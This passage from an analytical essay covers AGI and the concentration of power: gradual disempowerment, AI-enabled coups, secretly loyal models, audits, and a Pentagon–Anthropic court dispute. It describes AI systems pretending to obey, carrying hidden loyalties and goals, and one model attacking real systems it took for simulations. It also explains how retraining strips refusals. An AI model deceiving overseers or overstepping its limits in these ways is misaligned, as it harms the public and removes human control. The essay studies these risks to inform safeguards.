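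*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes how people could lose influence through competition between companies. In his story, companies adopt software that does managers' jobs, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, forming what he calls a production web. They retire their workers on very generous terms and sell goods so cheaply that nobody can prove in court that consumers are harmed. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people want to stop the companies, everyone depends on them. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

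Critch tells three versions of the story, and his main point is that they all end the same way. In the second, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with loose rules boom and the others relax theirs. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. So making a single company or AI system behave better might change very little unless somebody also reduced the competitive pressure. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, which is far higher than the argument alone can justify.

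Both stories are partly about machines that don't simply obey people. Christiano describes what may happen if people fail to make AI systems do what their users intend. In Critch's story, the companies have opaque objectives that began as useful business practices. Kulveit and colleagues go further, arguing that people could lose influence even if each AI system did its own job as requested.

### Who would hold the power?

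The influence that the dispatchers, voters and newspaper readers lost may have gone to a few owners, to the AI systems, or to nobody. Weber's idea of power as carrying out one's will despite resistance suggests a way to tell, which is to ask whether the largest owner of automated companies could make them stop expanding and spend their profits on public parks.

- If the systems obey and the region changes as she wished, she holds the power.
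- If they refuse, or pretend to obey and carry on, the AI systems hold it.
- If they obey but rivals take over their business within a month, and everything continues as before, nobody holds it. Any owner can leave the race, but none can change its direction.

All three outcomes leave fewer people whose choices matter, so all three concentrate power in the broad sense. Only rule by a few owners is extreme concentration. If AI systems hold the power, it may be concentrated among machines, for instance if copies of one model run most companies, but no group of people has gained it. If nobody holds power, the owners face the same competition as everyone else, although they are much more comfortable.

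Alignment rules out disobedient systems, but a few owners could still gain control, or people could lose influence without anyone taking it. Owners might also start with real control and gradually lose it as competition forced them to approve whatever their systems recommended. The difference matters for policy because breaking up a dominant company would take power away from its owner but could also create more competitors, which would increase the pressure to delegate.

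### Could people ask their AI for help?

The obvious objection is that owners and voters could tell their aligned AI systems to look after them. This is an especially serious problem for Critch's ending, because shareholders need water and an obedient company shouldn't use up the supply. It also isn't clear why a company whose AI cares about shareholders would end up producing for production's sake.

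Looking after people needn't cost much. Suppose that capital earns 30% a year. A company that reinvests everything grows by 30%, and one that spends 1% of its income on people's welfare grows by 29.7%. The first company would take 300 years to double in size relative to the second. In an economy that had grown enormously, 1% of income could keep everyone in comfort. If people's needs took 10% of income, however, the first company would double its relative size in about 30 years.

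Consulting people could put a company at a greater disadvantage than providing for their material needs, because a board that meets once a week delays decisions that its rivals' AI makes in minutes. The board might tell its AI chief executive to stop asking for approval, and an obedient one would stop, perhaps after warning that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely. The owners could reduce the problem by setting firm rules in advance, as people do with pension funds, or by having their AI systems negotiate a common limit with competitors. Competition law might forbid some of these agreements, but governments can change it.

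Being rich at the start does not guarantee lasting influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The landowners mostly remained comfortable, though, so their disempowerment was relative rather than absolute. The objection is therefore strongest against the sixth claim. Competition could well leave people with little influence over obedient machines, but they would starve only if the machines stopped obeying or the people directing the machines stopped caring about them.

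AI advisers might also help people notice what was happening and act together. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend research on AI "delegates" that would argue for people's interests fast enough to keep up. A good delegate could have told the ten haulage directors that they were heading for a bad result and drafted an agreement for them.

But an adviser can create dependence of its own. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this with an index of lost control:

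disempowerment at time t = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is what a person could have achieved without the adviser, and E[V(t)] is what she can expect to achieve at time t after dealing with it. Both are judged by her original goals. In the model, as the adviser's influence grows, she can achieve less by ignoring it, even though her goals haven't changed.

Suppose a farmer could earn 60 alone and earns 80 with an adviser. Her index is −20 (60 − 80), so she is better off. Ten years later she has forgotten how to plan a season and could earn only 30 without help. If the supplier then alters the adviser to favour its own seeds, she may earn just 45, and the index rises to 15 (60 − 45). She keeps the adviser because 45 is better than 30. Judging by the model, an outside limit on the adviser's influence would also limit this kind of loss. The model doesn't account for the possibility that the adviser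 changes what she wants.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots. It counts deference as disempowering only when it leads people to see reality less accurately or to make value judgements that aren't really their own. This is sensible, since people defer to doctors every day. The study warns that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the people in those teams are disempowered in this way. Such evidence could show how individuals lose control, but a society can lose influence even if every conversation is healthy, as the haulage example shows.

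Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for whole societies, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads is a little like the first measure, but it covers only one kind of work at one unusual company.

### Do the conditions hold together?

Critics also doubt that the process could run for long enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which a financial crash, a war or a popular revolt might interrupt. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi dispute another condition in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), denying that AGI offers a truly post-human bureaucracy. If governments still need human officials, those officials keep some influence.

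Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture that people who expect AI to displace humanity would, five or ten years ago, have predicted much more joblessness and disempowerment from today's systems than there is (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). This is fair evidence that capable AI displaces people more slowly than many expected. It is weaker evidence about how far displacement will eventually go, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep some of their importance until machines can compete with them at nearly everything. Ball acknowledged that he would have to reconsider if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones.

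There is also some tension in the argument, because AI has to be good enough to replace people almost everywhere, yet people must fail to use it to see the danger and agree on a remedy. Both could happen if companies have a strong incentive to buy AI that replaces workers and nobody has much incentive to pay for AI that helps millions of strangers coordinate. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions tend to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. People would then keep their votes and formal authority but lose actual power. Neither explanation makes the outcome inevitable, since a government could pay for AI that helps people coordinate, much as it pays for courts.

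### Handing over decisions on purpose

The haulage director delegated reluctantly, but other people may hand decisions to AI because they think it is right or because they see no alternative. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not want a superintelligence to rule humanity but saw no other option. Ball calls this attitude the silent consensus, which is also the title of his published lecture (*The Silent Consensus*, 2026). He said at Harvard that its adherents agree only that the outcome is inevitable, not that it is good, and that he despises it.

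The question became a public dispute on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), Madison Mills of Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. She cited remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. That month he also argued, with the same reasoning as the haulage director, that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Mills added that he expected many cases in which people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

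An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had defended democratic oversight, but The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his earlier remarks on the topic. Axios stood by its report.

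Meta's Alexandr Wang had already publicly opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said people should have agency over the future. Anthropic's Dario Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating such slogans without changing their products, as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). The three executives' stated positions on whether AI should govern are quite close.

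Amodei mainly answered by distinguishing between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. There is a good case for delegating tasks because, if a machine drives more safely than people do, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths. Amodei also accepted that society might need to slow or stop some uses of AI, for example if they threatened severe job losses or let AI build its successors without enough human supervision.

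Every decision in the haulage example was about a task, and nobody voted to be governed by AI. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, and a city that regretted adopting the cars could train drivers again within a few years. A health ministry that lets AI decide which hospitals to fund has also delegated a task, but the decision binds people who never agreed to it, and the ministry may soon have no staff who could make a different one. A government that delegates such a decision should therefore keep enough trained staff to take it back.

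## How a few people could come to command obedient AI

Competition could take decisions away from people without giving them to anyone else. But a few people could also end up in charge of obedient AI systems, and they might have sought that control for respectable reasons. They might want to beat a rival they think would be worse, or to keep a dangerous model away from criminals, as Anthropic did when it let only selected companies use Claude Mythos. An emergency such as a cyberattack on hospitals calls for quick decisions by someone with authority. And if several developers are rushing, merging them into one careful project might prevent an accident.

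### How sensible steps remove checks

Imagine a democracy with three AI companies and a conscientious prime minister. Over four years, it takes the following steps.

| Step | Reason for it | Check that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The companies stop selling their strongest models | One of the models can find flaws in almost any software | Universities and newspapers can no longer test what the strongest models do |
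| The government merges the companies into one project | A dictatorship is three months behind, and the companies are cutting corners to beat each other | Unhappy researchers have no competitor to join, and no rival model is good enough to expose faults in the project's |
| The project cuts the number of people with full access from 3,000 to 30 and gives the others' work to AI | Police find a spy among the staff | Far fewer people could notice an improper order and report it |
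| Parliament lets the prime minister direct the project for 90 days without a committee's approval | A cyberattack shuts down power stations | Nobody else has to agree to what the systems do |
| The army replaces most of its infantry with the project's drones | The dictatorship has already done so | Few soldiers are left who could refuse an order |

The attacks continue, so parliament keeps renewing the 90 days. In the fifth year, the prime minister is behind in the polls. She sincerely believes that her opponent would put incompetent people in charge of the project, and she uses her emergency powers to postpone the election until the attacks stop. She needs only the 30 people at the project and a few officers to go along with this, whereas four years earlier she would have needed thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers.

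She has not planned any of this, but the steps are hard to reverse. To restore competition, the government would have to hand a dangerous model to companies whose staff included a spy.

Narrower measures could have met most of the same needs. Parliament could have let technical staff from the courts test the restricted models, and allowed the emergency powers to continue only if the opposition agreed. The three companies could have shared their safety research without merging. Each measure would have meant giving up some speed or secrecy, which is hard to defend in the week after an attack.

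### Whether careful developers should race to lead

The wish to beat a worse rival is also a common reason for building powerful AI. Anthropic warns about the dangers of AI while building some of the most capable models. The company calls this "a calculated bet" in a passage quoted by Hacker News commenter kouteiheika. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

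On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement objects that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that people might lose control of such AI or that it might concentrate power. It also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests and trying to amass power in the name of the greater good. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) count more than 1,000 signatories in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter. The signatories disagree more about what should be done instead, and include both Nate Soares, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster.

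Jacob Coxon, who spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) adds that the chief executives who signed a 2023 warning about extinction have sped up since, and that companies released stronger models soon after their leaders endorsed a slowdown in September 2026.

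This evidence doesn't settle whether the bet is a good one, because a company that sincerely believed in it would also keep releasing stronger models. The answer depends partly on how much an extra competitor makes everyone hurry. Suppose a careless developer would cause a disaster 30% of the time if it led, and a careful one 10% of the time. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 30%. If it joins and has an even chance of leading, the risk falls to 20% before counting the effect of hurrying. If hurrying adds 5 percentage points to both developers' risks, the total is 25%, and joining is still worthwhile. If it adds 10 points, joining makes no difference, and if it adds 15, joining raises the risk to 35%.

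Nobody knows the figures, and a developer estimating them has an obvious reason to choose favourable ones. It may also be wrong about which developer is the careful one. Each company that acts on the belief that powerful AI is coming regardless makes that belief more likely to be true.

The calculation also covers only accidents. Power could be as badly distributed if the careful developer wins as if anyone else does, since a few people would still control the best AI. In response to Anthropic's bet, kouteiheika argued that the real danger is a technology kept behind closed doors and monopolised by the rich and powerful. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people, however often their executives endorse democratic oversight. A careful developer could partly answer these objections by giving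 up some control in advance, for example by accepting outside limits on how it uses its best models.

### Why seizing power has taken many people

Some people would want such control for its own sake. Until now, even the most ruthless of them have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decrees and engineers to keep the electricity on. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to take power, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

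Large plots are also hard to keep secret. Suppose that each person who helps with a plot has a 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 10 people has a 90% chance of staying secret, and one that needs 100 has a 37% chance. With 1,000 people, the chance is about one in 23,000. (This assumes that each decides independently. In reality, one refusal may encourage others, or one arrest may frighten them into silence.)

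A million copies of the same AI model will probably respond to an order in much the same way, so they provide about as much protection against a coup as one soldier, and much less than a million people would. If the model reliably refuses to help with a coup, the plotters lose their whole army at once, but if it obeys, the extra copies add no protection.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways advanced AI could remove the need for willing helpers. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyberattacks. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

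The first risk is AI that is openly loyal to one office-holder. A president could insist that military systems obey him even when his orders are illegal. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious about replacing soldiers, but they worry that competition with other countries will rush them. The president wouldn't need to replace every soldier, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. He might not need the army either. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes how a leader, elected or not, could subdue the opposition by using AI to improve surveillance and policing. If people went on strike, he could replace them with AI. He could also do without many of the supporters whom rulers normally have to reward.

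An AI system might also appear to serve the law and the public while secretly serving whoever arranged its training. The most worrying candidate is the head of an AI company, especially one who has replaced the research staff with AI. He could tell his systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him, and those successors could do the same to theirs, until secretly loyal systems were running an army. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they get a chance to act on them. Nobody has shown that a secret loyalty would survive several generations of training and an army's checks.

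The third risk is exclusive access. If a few executives or officials had the only AI that was much better than human experts, they could use it to plan a coup and to make other AI systems loyal to them, while everyone else had weaker tools for noticing and resisting the coup. This risk grows with their technical lead.

Davidson and colleagues tell a story that combines all three risks with decent motives. In 2030, the American government centralises AI development in Project Prometheus to protect national security. Its director, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. When the president later tries to escalate a conflict with another country, Reeves has robots surround the White House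 and promises a more rational form of government.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks that seizing power by force is much harder than many people suggest. He is discussing AI systems acting on their own, which would start without legal authority. A president or general plotting to seize power already commands part of the armed forces, so the objection applies less to them than to the head of a company.

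### A 23% chance

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter that November, tries to estimate how likely these routes are. It gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that engineers solve alignment.

Most of this risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's leader allying with a top AI company. The routes through company leaders come to only about 8%, mainly because a company's own government could notice its growing power and stop it.

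These figures come partly from nonplus's gut estimates of the totals and partly from a simple model, whose inputs are gut estimates on smaller questions. Small changes in those inputs can change the result a lot. If a route has four steps and each is 60% likely given the ones before, the whole route has a 13% chance. At 70% per step the chance is 24%, and at 50% it is 6%. Honest people could easily differ by 10 points on a question such as whether an army would notice a hidden loyalty. nonplus acknowledges that the ranges are wide.

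The 23% applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and engineers solve alignment. Someone who thought the first was 80% likely, and that engineers would then have a 50% chance of solving alignment, would multiply 23% by both and get about 9%. She would also have to add any chance of such an outcome without superintelligence.

The estimate is one informed person's opinion, and nobody can check it against past cases because no government or company has ever controlled humanity's future. It is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but a poor basis for deciding whether the risk is, say, 15% or 30%. The ranking of the routes deserves somewhat more weight than the total because others can assess the reason for it, which is that governments, unlike companies, have police, armies and courts.

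Policies that guard against one of the two largest routes can also make the other more likely. A democracy that fears an autocracy might merge its AI companies and put them under the head of government. That could make the first route less likely, but it would put in place much of what the second requires.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic and the American government fought in court over who may limit what a model does. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Both use machines for work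 that previously required the cooperation of many people.

Neither side gave way, and the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each decision in a different court. A federal court in California suspended one of them in March, according to Anthropic's brief in the other case (Anthropic, 2026), and ruled against the government in August. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), the court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech.

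On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude as well as writing them into contracts. The trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way overseas, which left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. Katsas rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

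Both rulings can stand because they concern separate decisions under separate laws, as the government argued in a filing reported in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

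The law in the Washington case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. A limit that the supplier announces in advance doesn't look much like sabotage. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the court for widening the definition and leaving contractors uncertain. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported the argument of Anthropic's lawyer that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it. But the ruling also keeps other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

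The government has a strong claim to choose its own tools. Anthropic's managers don't answer to voters, and a company that could switch off an army's software in wartime would be very powerful, even if it used that power only to prevent abuses. But that doesn't mean the president or the defence secretary should set the limits alone. Congress could write both of Anthropic's exceptions into law, or reject them, and its decision would bind every supplier and every later president. Without such a law, the limits last only as long as a company insists on them and the government still wants to buy from it.

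The dispute is also mildly reassuring about nonplus's second route, in which a head of government and an AI company work together, because here the two were opposing each other in open court. If a company had quietly agreed to everything, there would have been no lawsuit, and outsiders might never have learned what it agreed to.

### Models that refuse

AI developers could train their models to refuse to help anyone seize power. This would restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials have provided. Anthropic takes this approach in its constitution for Claude, a document of principles that it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. It also asks Claude to judge legitimacy by considering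 whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

A simpler rule would be to have models obey the law, as Cotra recommends. A model that only followed the law might well have helped the prime minister who postponed the election, because parliament had given her emergency powers. A model that judged legitimacy might have refused, but it would then have overruled an elected parliament based on principles chosen by a company, and it might have been wrong about the emergency. Obeying the law is easier to check and depends less on the developer's opinions, but it fails against a leader who can change the law first.

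Neither kind of training is fully reliable. In the 2026 break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems after reasoning that they were simulated. A model that would refuse to join a coup might likewise help with one it mistook for an exercise, or carry out a harmless-looking part of a plan it couldn't see in full.

Anyone with the model's parameters and enough chips, including the developer, can remove this safeguard by training the model again. Anthropic says that its constitution covers only its general-access models, and that it trains some specialised models differently. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions, which follow instructions without refusing, for purposes such as testing what a model can do. In the comments on *AI-enabled coups*, a reader asked why anyone should make helpful-only versions at all. A reply suggested that companies could do everyday work with models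 that still refuse some things, make unrestricted versions only for particular tests, and delete them afterwards. This precaution seems easy to take, though somebody would have to check that the company had followed it.

A government can avoid the safeguard of a model's built-in refusals by buying from another supplier. The Washington court treated Claude's refusals as part of the reason the Pentagon could exclude it.

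Making the refusals impossible to remove would stop a plotter from removing them. But another reader replied that if an AI's values turned out to be terrible, people would then be stuck with them, and that people must be able to adjust any kind of alignment. The most promising way out of this dilemma is to let people change the rules only when several independent groups agree, such as the company, a court and a committee of the legislature, because a plotter would then have to win over all of them.

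### Access for outsiders

Exclusive access is the easiest of the three risks to reduce, because companies could give more people the same tools, either by selling them to the general public, as Cotra recommends, or by sharing them more selectively. Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours that she was excited about giving several branches of government the best AI systems. A court or parliament could then use an equally capable model to examine an emergency decree or check the army's software for irregularities.

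Selling models to the public conflicts with one good reason for concentrating access, which is to keep dangerous models from criminals. Giving access to courts, legislators and a few independent laboratories conflicts with it much less, if at all, so that is probably the better rule for the most dangerous models. But giving more people access also creates more opportunities for theft. One reader of the coup report worried that hackers could impersonate a trusted official or secretly alter a model's training, in which case limiting legitimate users to a small group wouldn't help.

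The developer could weaken an access rule by giving outsiders a slower or less capable version, and the executive could weaken it by declaring the best models secret. If the rule were in a statute, only the legislature could repeal it, but a majority loyal to a leader might do so if asked. Outsiders would also need enough compute to use the model properly, because a parliamentary committee limited to 100 questions a day could not keep up with a ministry running a million copies.

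### Audits

To find hidden loyalties, outside auditors need to examine how a developer trained its model as well as test the finished model. If a hidden loyalty appeared in only one situation in a billion, an auditor who tried a million situations at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. She would have a better chance if she could also inspect the training data, see who had changed the code and examine the model's internal workings. Davidson and colleagues recommend such audits, along with monitoring what AI systems do inside the company and security measures that stop insiders from tampering with training. They admit that detection could be very difficult if the developer's technology were far ahead of the auditors'.

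Whether an audit protects the public depends on who receives the results. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. Such an audit might catch a rogue engineer, but it offers little protection against a chief executive who controls the board and could end the audit at any time.

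A public auditor would be harder for a company to dismiss, but a government could capture it more easily. A reader of the coup report warned that leaders who believed in the danger might put their own allies in charge of AI companies and call it a safeguard. The auditor should therefore answer to more than one branch of government, serve a fixed term, and be required to publish at least a summary of its findings.

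### Several suppliers

An army or a ministry could also buy AI from several companies. Whether this makes a coup harder depends on how many of the systems a plotter needs. Suppose there are three systems, each with an independent 10% chance of helping him. If he needs all three, his chance of getting enough help is 0.1%. If he needs only one, it is about 27%, which is higher than the 10% with a single supplier. Buying from several companies therefore helps only if the systems can block one another, for example if two of them must approve any order to use force inside the country.

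Even then, a weakness in one system might well exist in all three. Cotra expects the AI systems that run different countries' armed forces to be trained in broadly similar ways, and the same is probably true of systems from rival companies in one country.

Competition can also weaken the suppliers' limits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all previously banned military uses and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. If one company refuses a kind of work, the government can usually find another that accepts it. The French company Mistral told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that letting a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is also a risk. Customers can add the controls they want to an open-weight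 model like Mistral's, but they can also remove the ones they don't want, which matters most when the customer has an army.

A head of government can remove this safeguard by choosing one supplier, or by merging them all, as the prime minister did. A law requiring several suppliers would make that harder, particularly if suspending it in an emergency required parliament's consent.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. They still think safeguards could greatly reduce the risk, partly because people may consider a coup only when they see a clear opportunity. They also argue that even very powerful people have reason to accept safeguards now, while none of them can be sure of ending up in control. A president who expects to lose the next election, for instance, has good reason to make sure his successor can't command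 the army's drones alone.

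## What earlier technologies did to the distribution of power

Nobody can yet test arguments about AGI and power on AGI, but many of their premises are general claims about technology that also apply to looms, ships and bombs. Oil states and mass armies provide some evidence on whether rulers share power with people they don't need. Five other cases are relevant to other premises, but each differs from AI in ways that limit the comparison.

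### Did the gains reach British workers?

People who are relaxed about automation often cite the Industrial Revolution. Machines took over a lot of work, yet workers ended up far richer than their great-grandparents. The same might happen with AI if productivity gains reach workers without anyone arranging it.

In Britain, wages lagged behind output for decades during industrialisation. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (what people's pay could buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the slow period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. By Allen's estimates, workers' share of national income fell from about 60% to about half before it recovered, and the annual return on capital rose from around 10% to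 over 20%.

Economists still dispute these figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, puts the rise in output per worker at 39%. Estimates of the rise in wages depend on whose pay and price records one uses. The 12% figure comes from Charles Feinstein, and Allen's own price index raises it to 18%. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35%, and Gregory Clark estimates 46.5%.

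| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780 to 1840 | Change relative to output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | Down 19% |
| Feinstein, with Allen's prices | 18% | Down 15% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | Down 3% |
| Clark | 46.5% | Up 5% |

Clark's figures show no pause. Neither Allen nor Crafts finds them more convincing than Feinstein's, so there probably was a pause, but a milder one than the usual comparison of 46% with 12% suggests.

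Crafts also denies that labour's share fell. Suppose a worker makes ten yards of cloth a week, which sell for 20 shillings, and earns 12 shillings. A new machine lets him make twenty yards, but the price of cloth halves, so his output still sells for 20 shillings. If he still earns 12, his share stays at 60%. But if he spends most of his pay on bread, he is hardly better off despite producing twice as much, and the gain goes to whoever buys the cloth. Something like this happened in Britain, where cotton goods made up about 42% of exports by 1815, and export prices fell by about 44% relative to import prices between 1801 and 1840. Crafts estimates that labour's share was about 56% in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Profits' share also grew, but at the expense of landowners.

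He concludes that the Industrial Revolution is not an example of rapid automation reducing labour's share, because productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year in the 60 years after 1770. The population was also growing so fast that, in earlier times, he would have expected real wages to fall by about a quarter by 1820. The period is therefore a weak test of what would happen if AI automated most work in a decade or two.

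National averages also don't show what happened to the people whose work machines took over. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe the handloom weavers, most of whom worked at home. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century but only about 300 by 1795. Cheaper yarn increased the demand for weavers, so they earned well and many former spinners joined them. Then factory owners installed power looms. A handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, when Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers. Pay fell this far while machines still did only part of the weaving, though the influx of new weavers probably contributed.

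The weavers also lost power over their time. A family working at home could choose when to work and eat, but in a factory the owner decided. Owners in the same area also agreed not to hire workers who had left one another's mills. Tens of thousands of weavers kept weaving at home even after factories paid better, partly because there were few other jobs and partly because they valued their independence.

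### Why wages eventually rose

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson give two reasons for the later rise in wages. From about 1850, new technology created many tasks that needed people, such as running railways, repairing machines and keeping accounts. Workers also gained the power to claim a share of the proceeds, because more of them got the vote and trade unions won the right to negotiate pay. The government had earlier stopped workers from bargaining together.

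In Equitable Growth's *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*, Acemoglu says there was "nothing automatic" about workers sharing in the gains from new technology. In one of his more recent examples, the dockworkers' union on the American west coast accepted shipping containers but won a reorganisation of the work that led to more jobs and higher pay. The IMF (2023), reviewing Acemoglu's book, describes a similar combination of new tasks and strong unions in the three decades after the Second World War, when labour's share of income rose.

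Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital, and his explanation leaves out unions and voters. In his model, the new technology needed more capital than Britain had, so capital earned high returns. Its owners saved part of their profits, and by the middle of the century they had built enough mills, houses and railways for wages to rise with productivity. When Allen simulates the same period without population growth, the pause disappears, because there are fewer new workers to equip.

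The model reproduces the timing of the change well. Wages were already rising in the 1840s, a generation before the reform of 1867 gave many working men the vote, which counts against politics as the original cause. Politics may still explain much of what happened later, including shorter hours and limits on child labour.

On either explanation, British workers gained because employers still needed them. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at only about 0.2, which means that machines could not easily replace workers. Full automation would end employers' need for workers, a possibility the economist David Ricardo considered. He told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he later changed his mind, probably because of the weavers. In an 1821 letter, he wrote that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand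 for labor".

### Did Britain's lead compound?

The first country to industrialise has more machines, more experienced engineers and more profits to invest than its rivals, so one might expect its lead to keep growing. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* includes the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of countries' shares of world manufacturing.

| Share of world manufacturing | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
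|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% |
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| South Asia | 24.5% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

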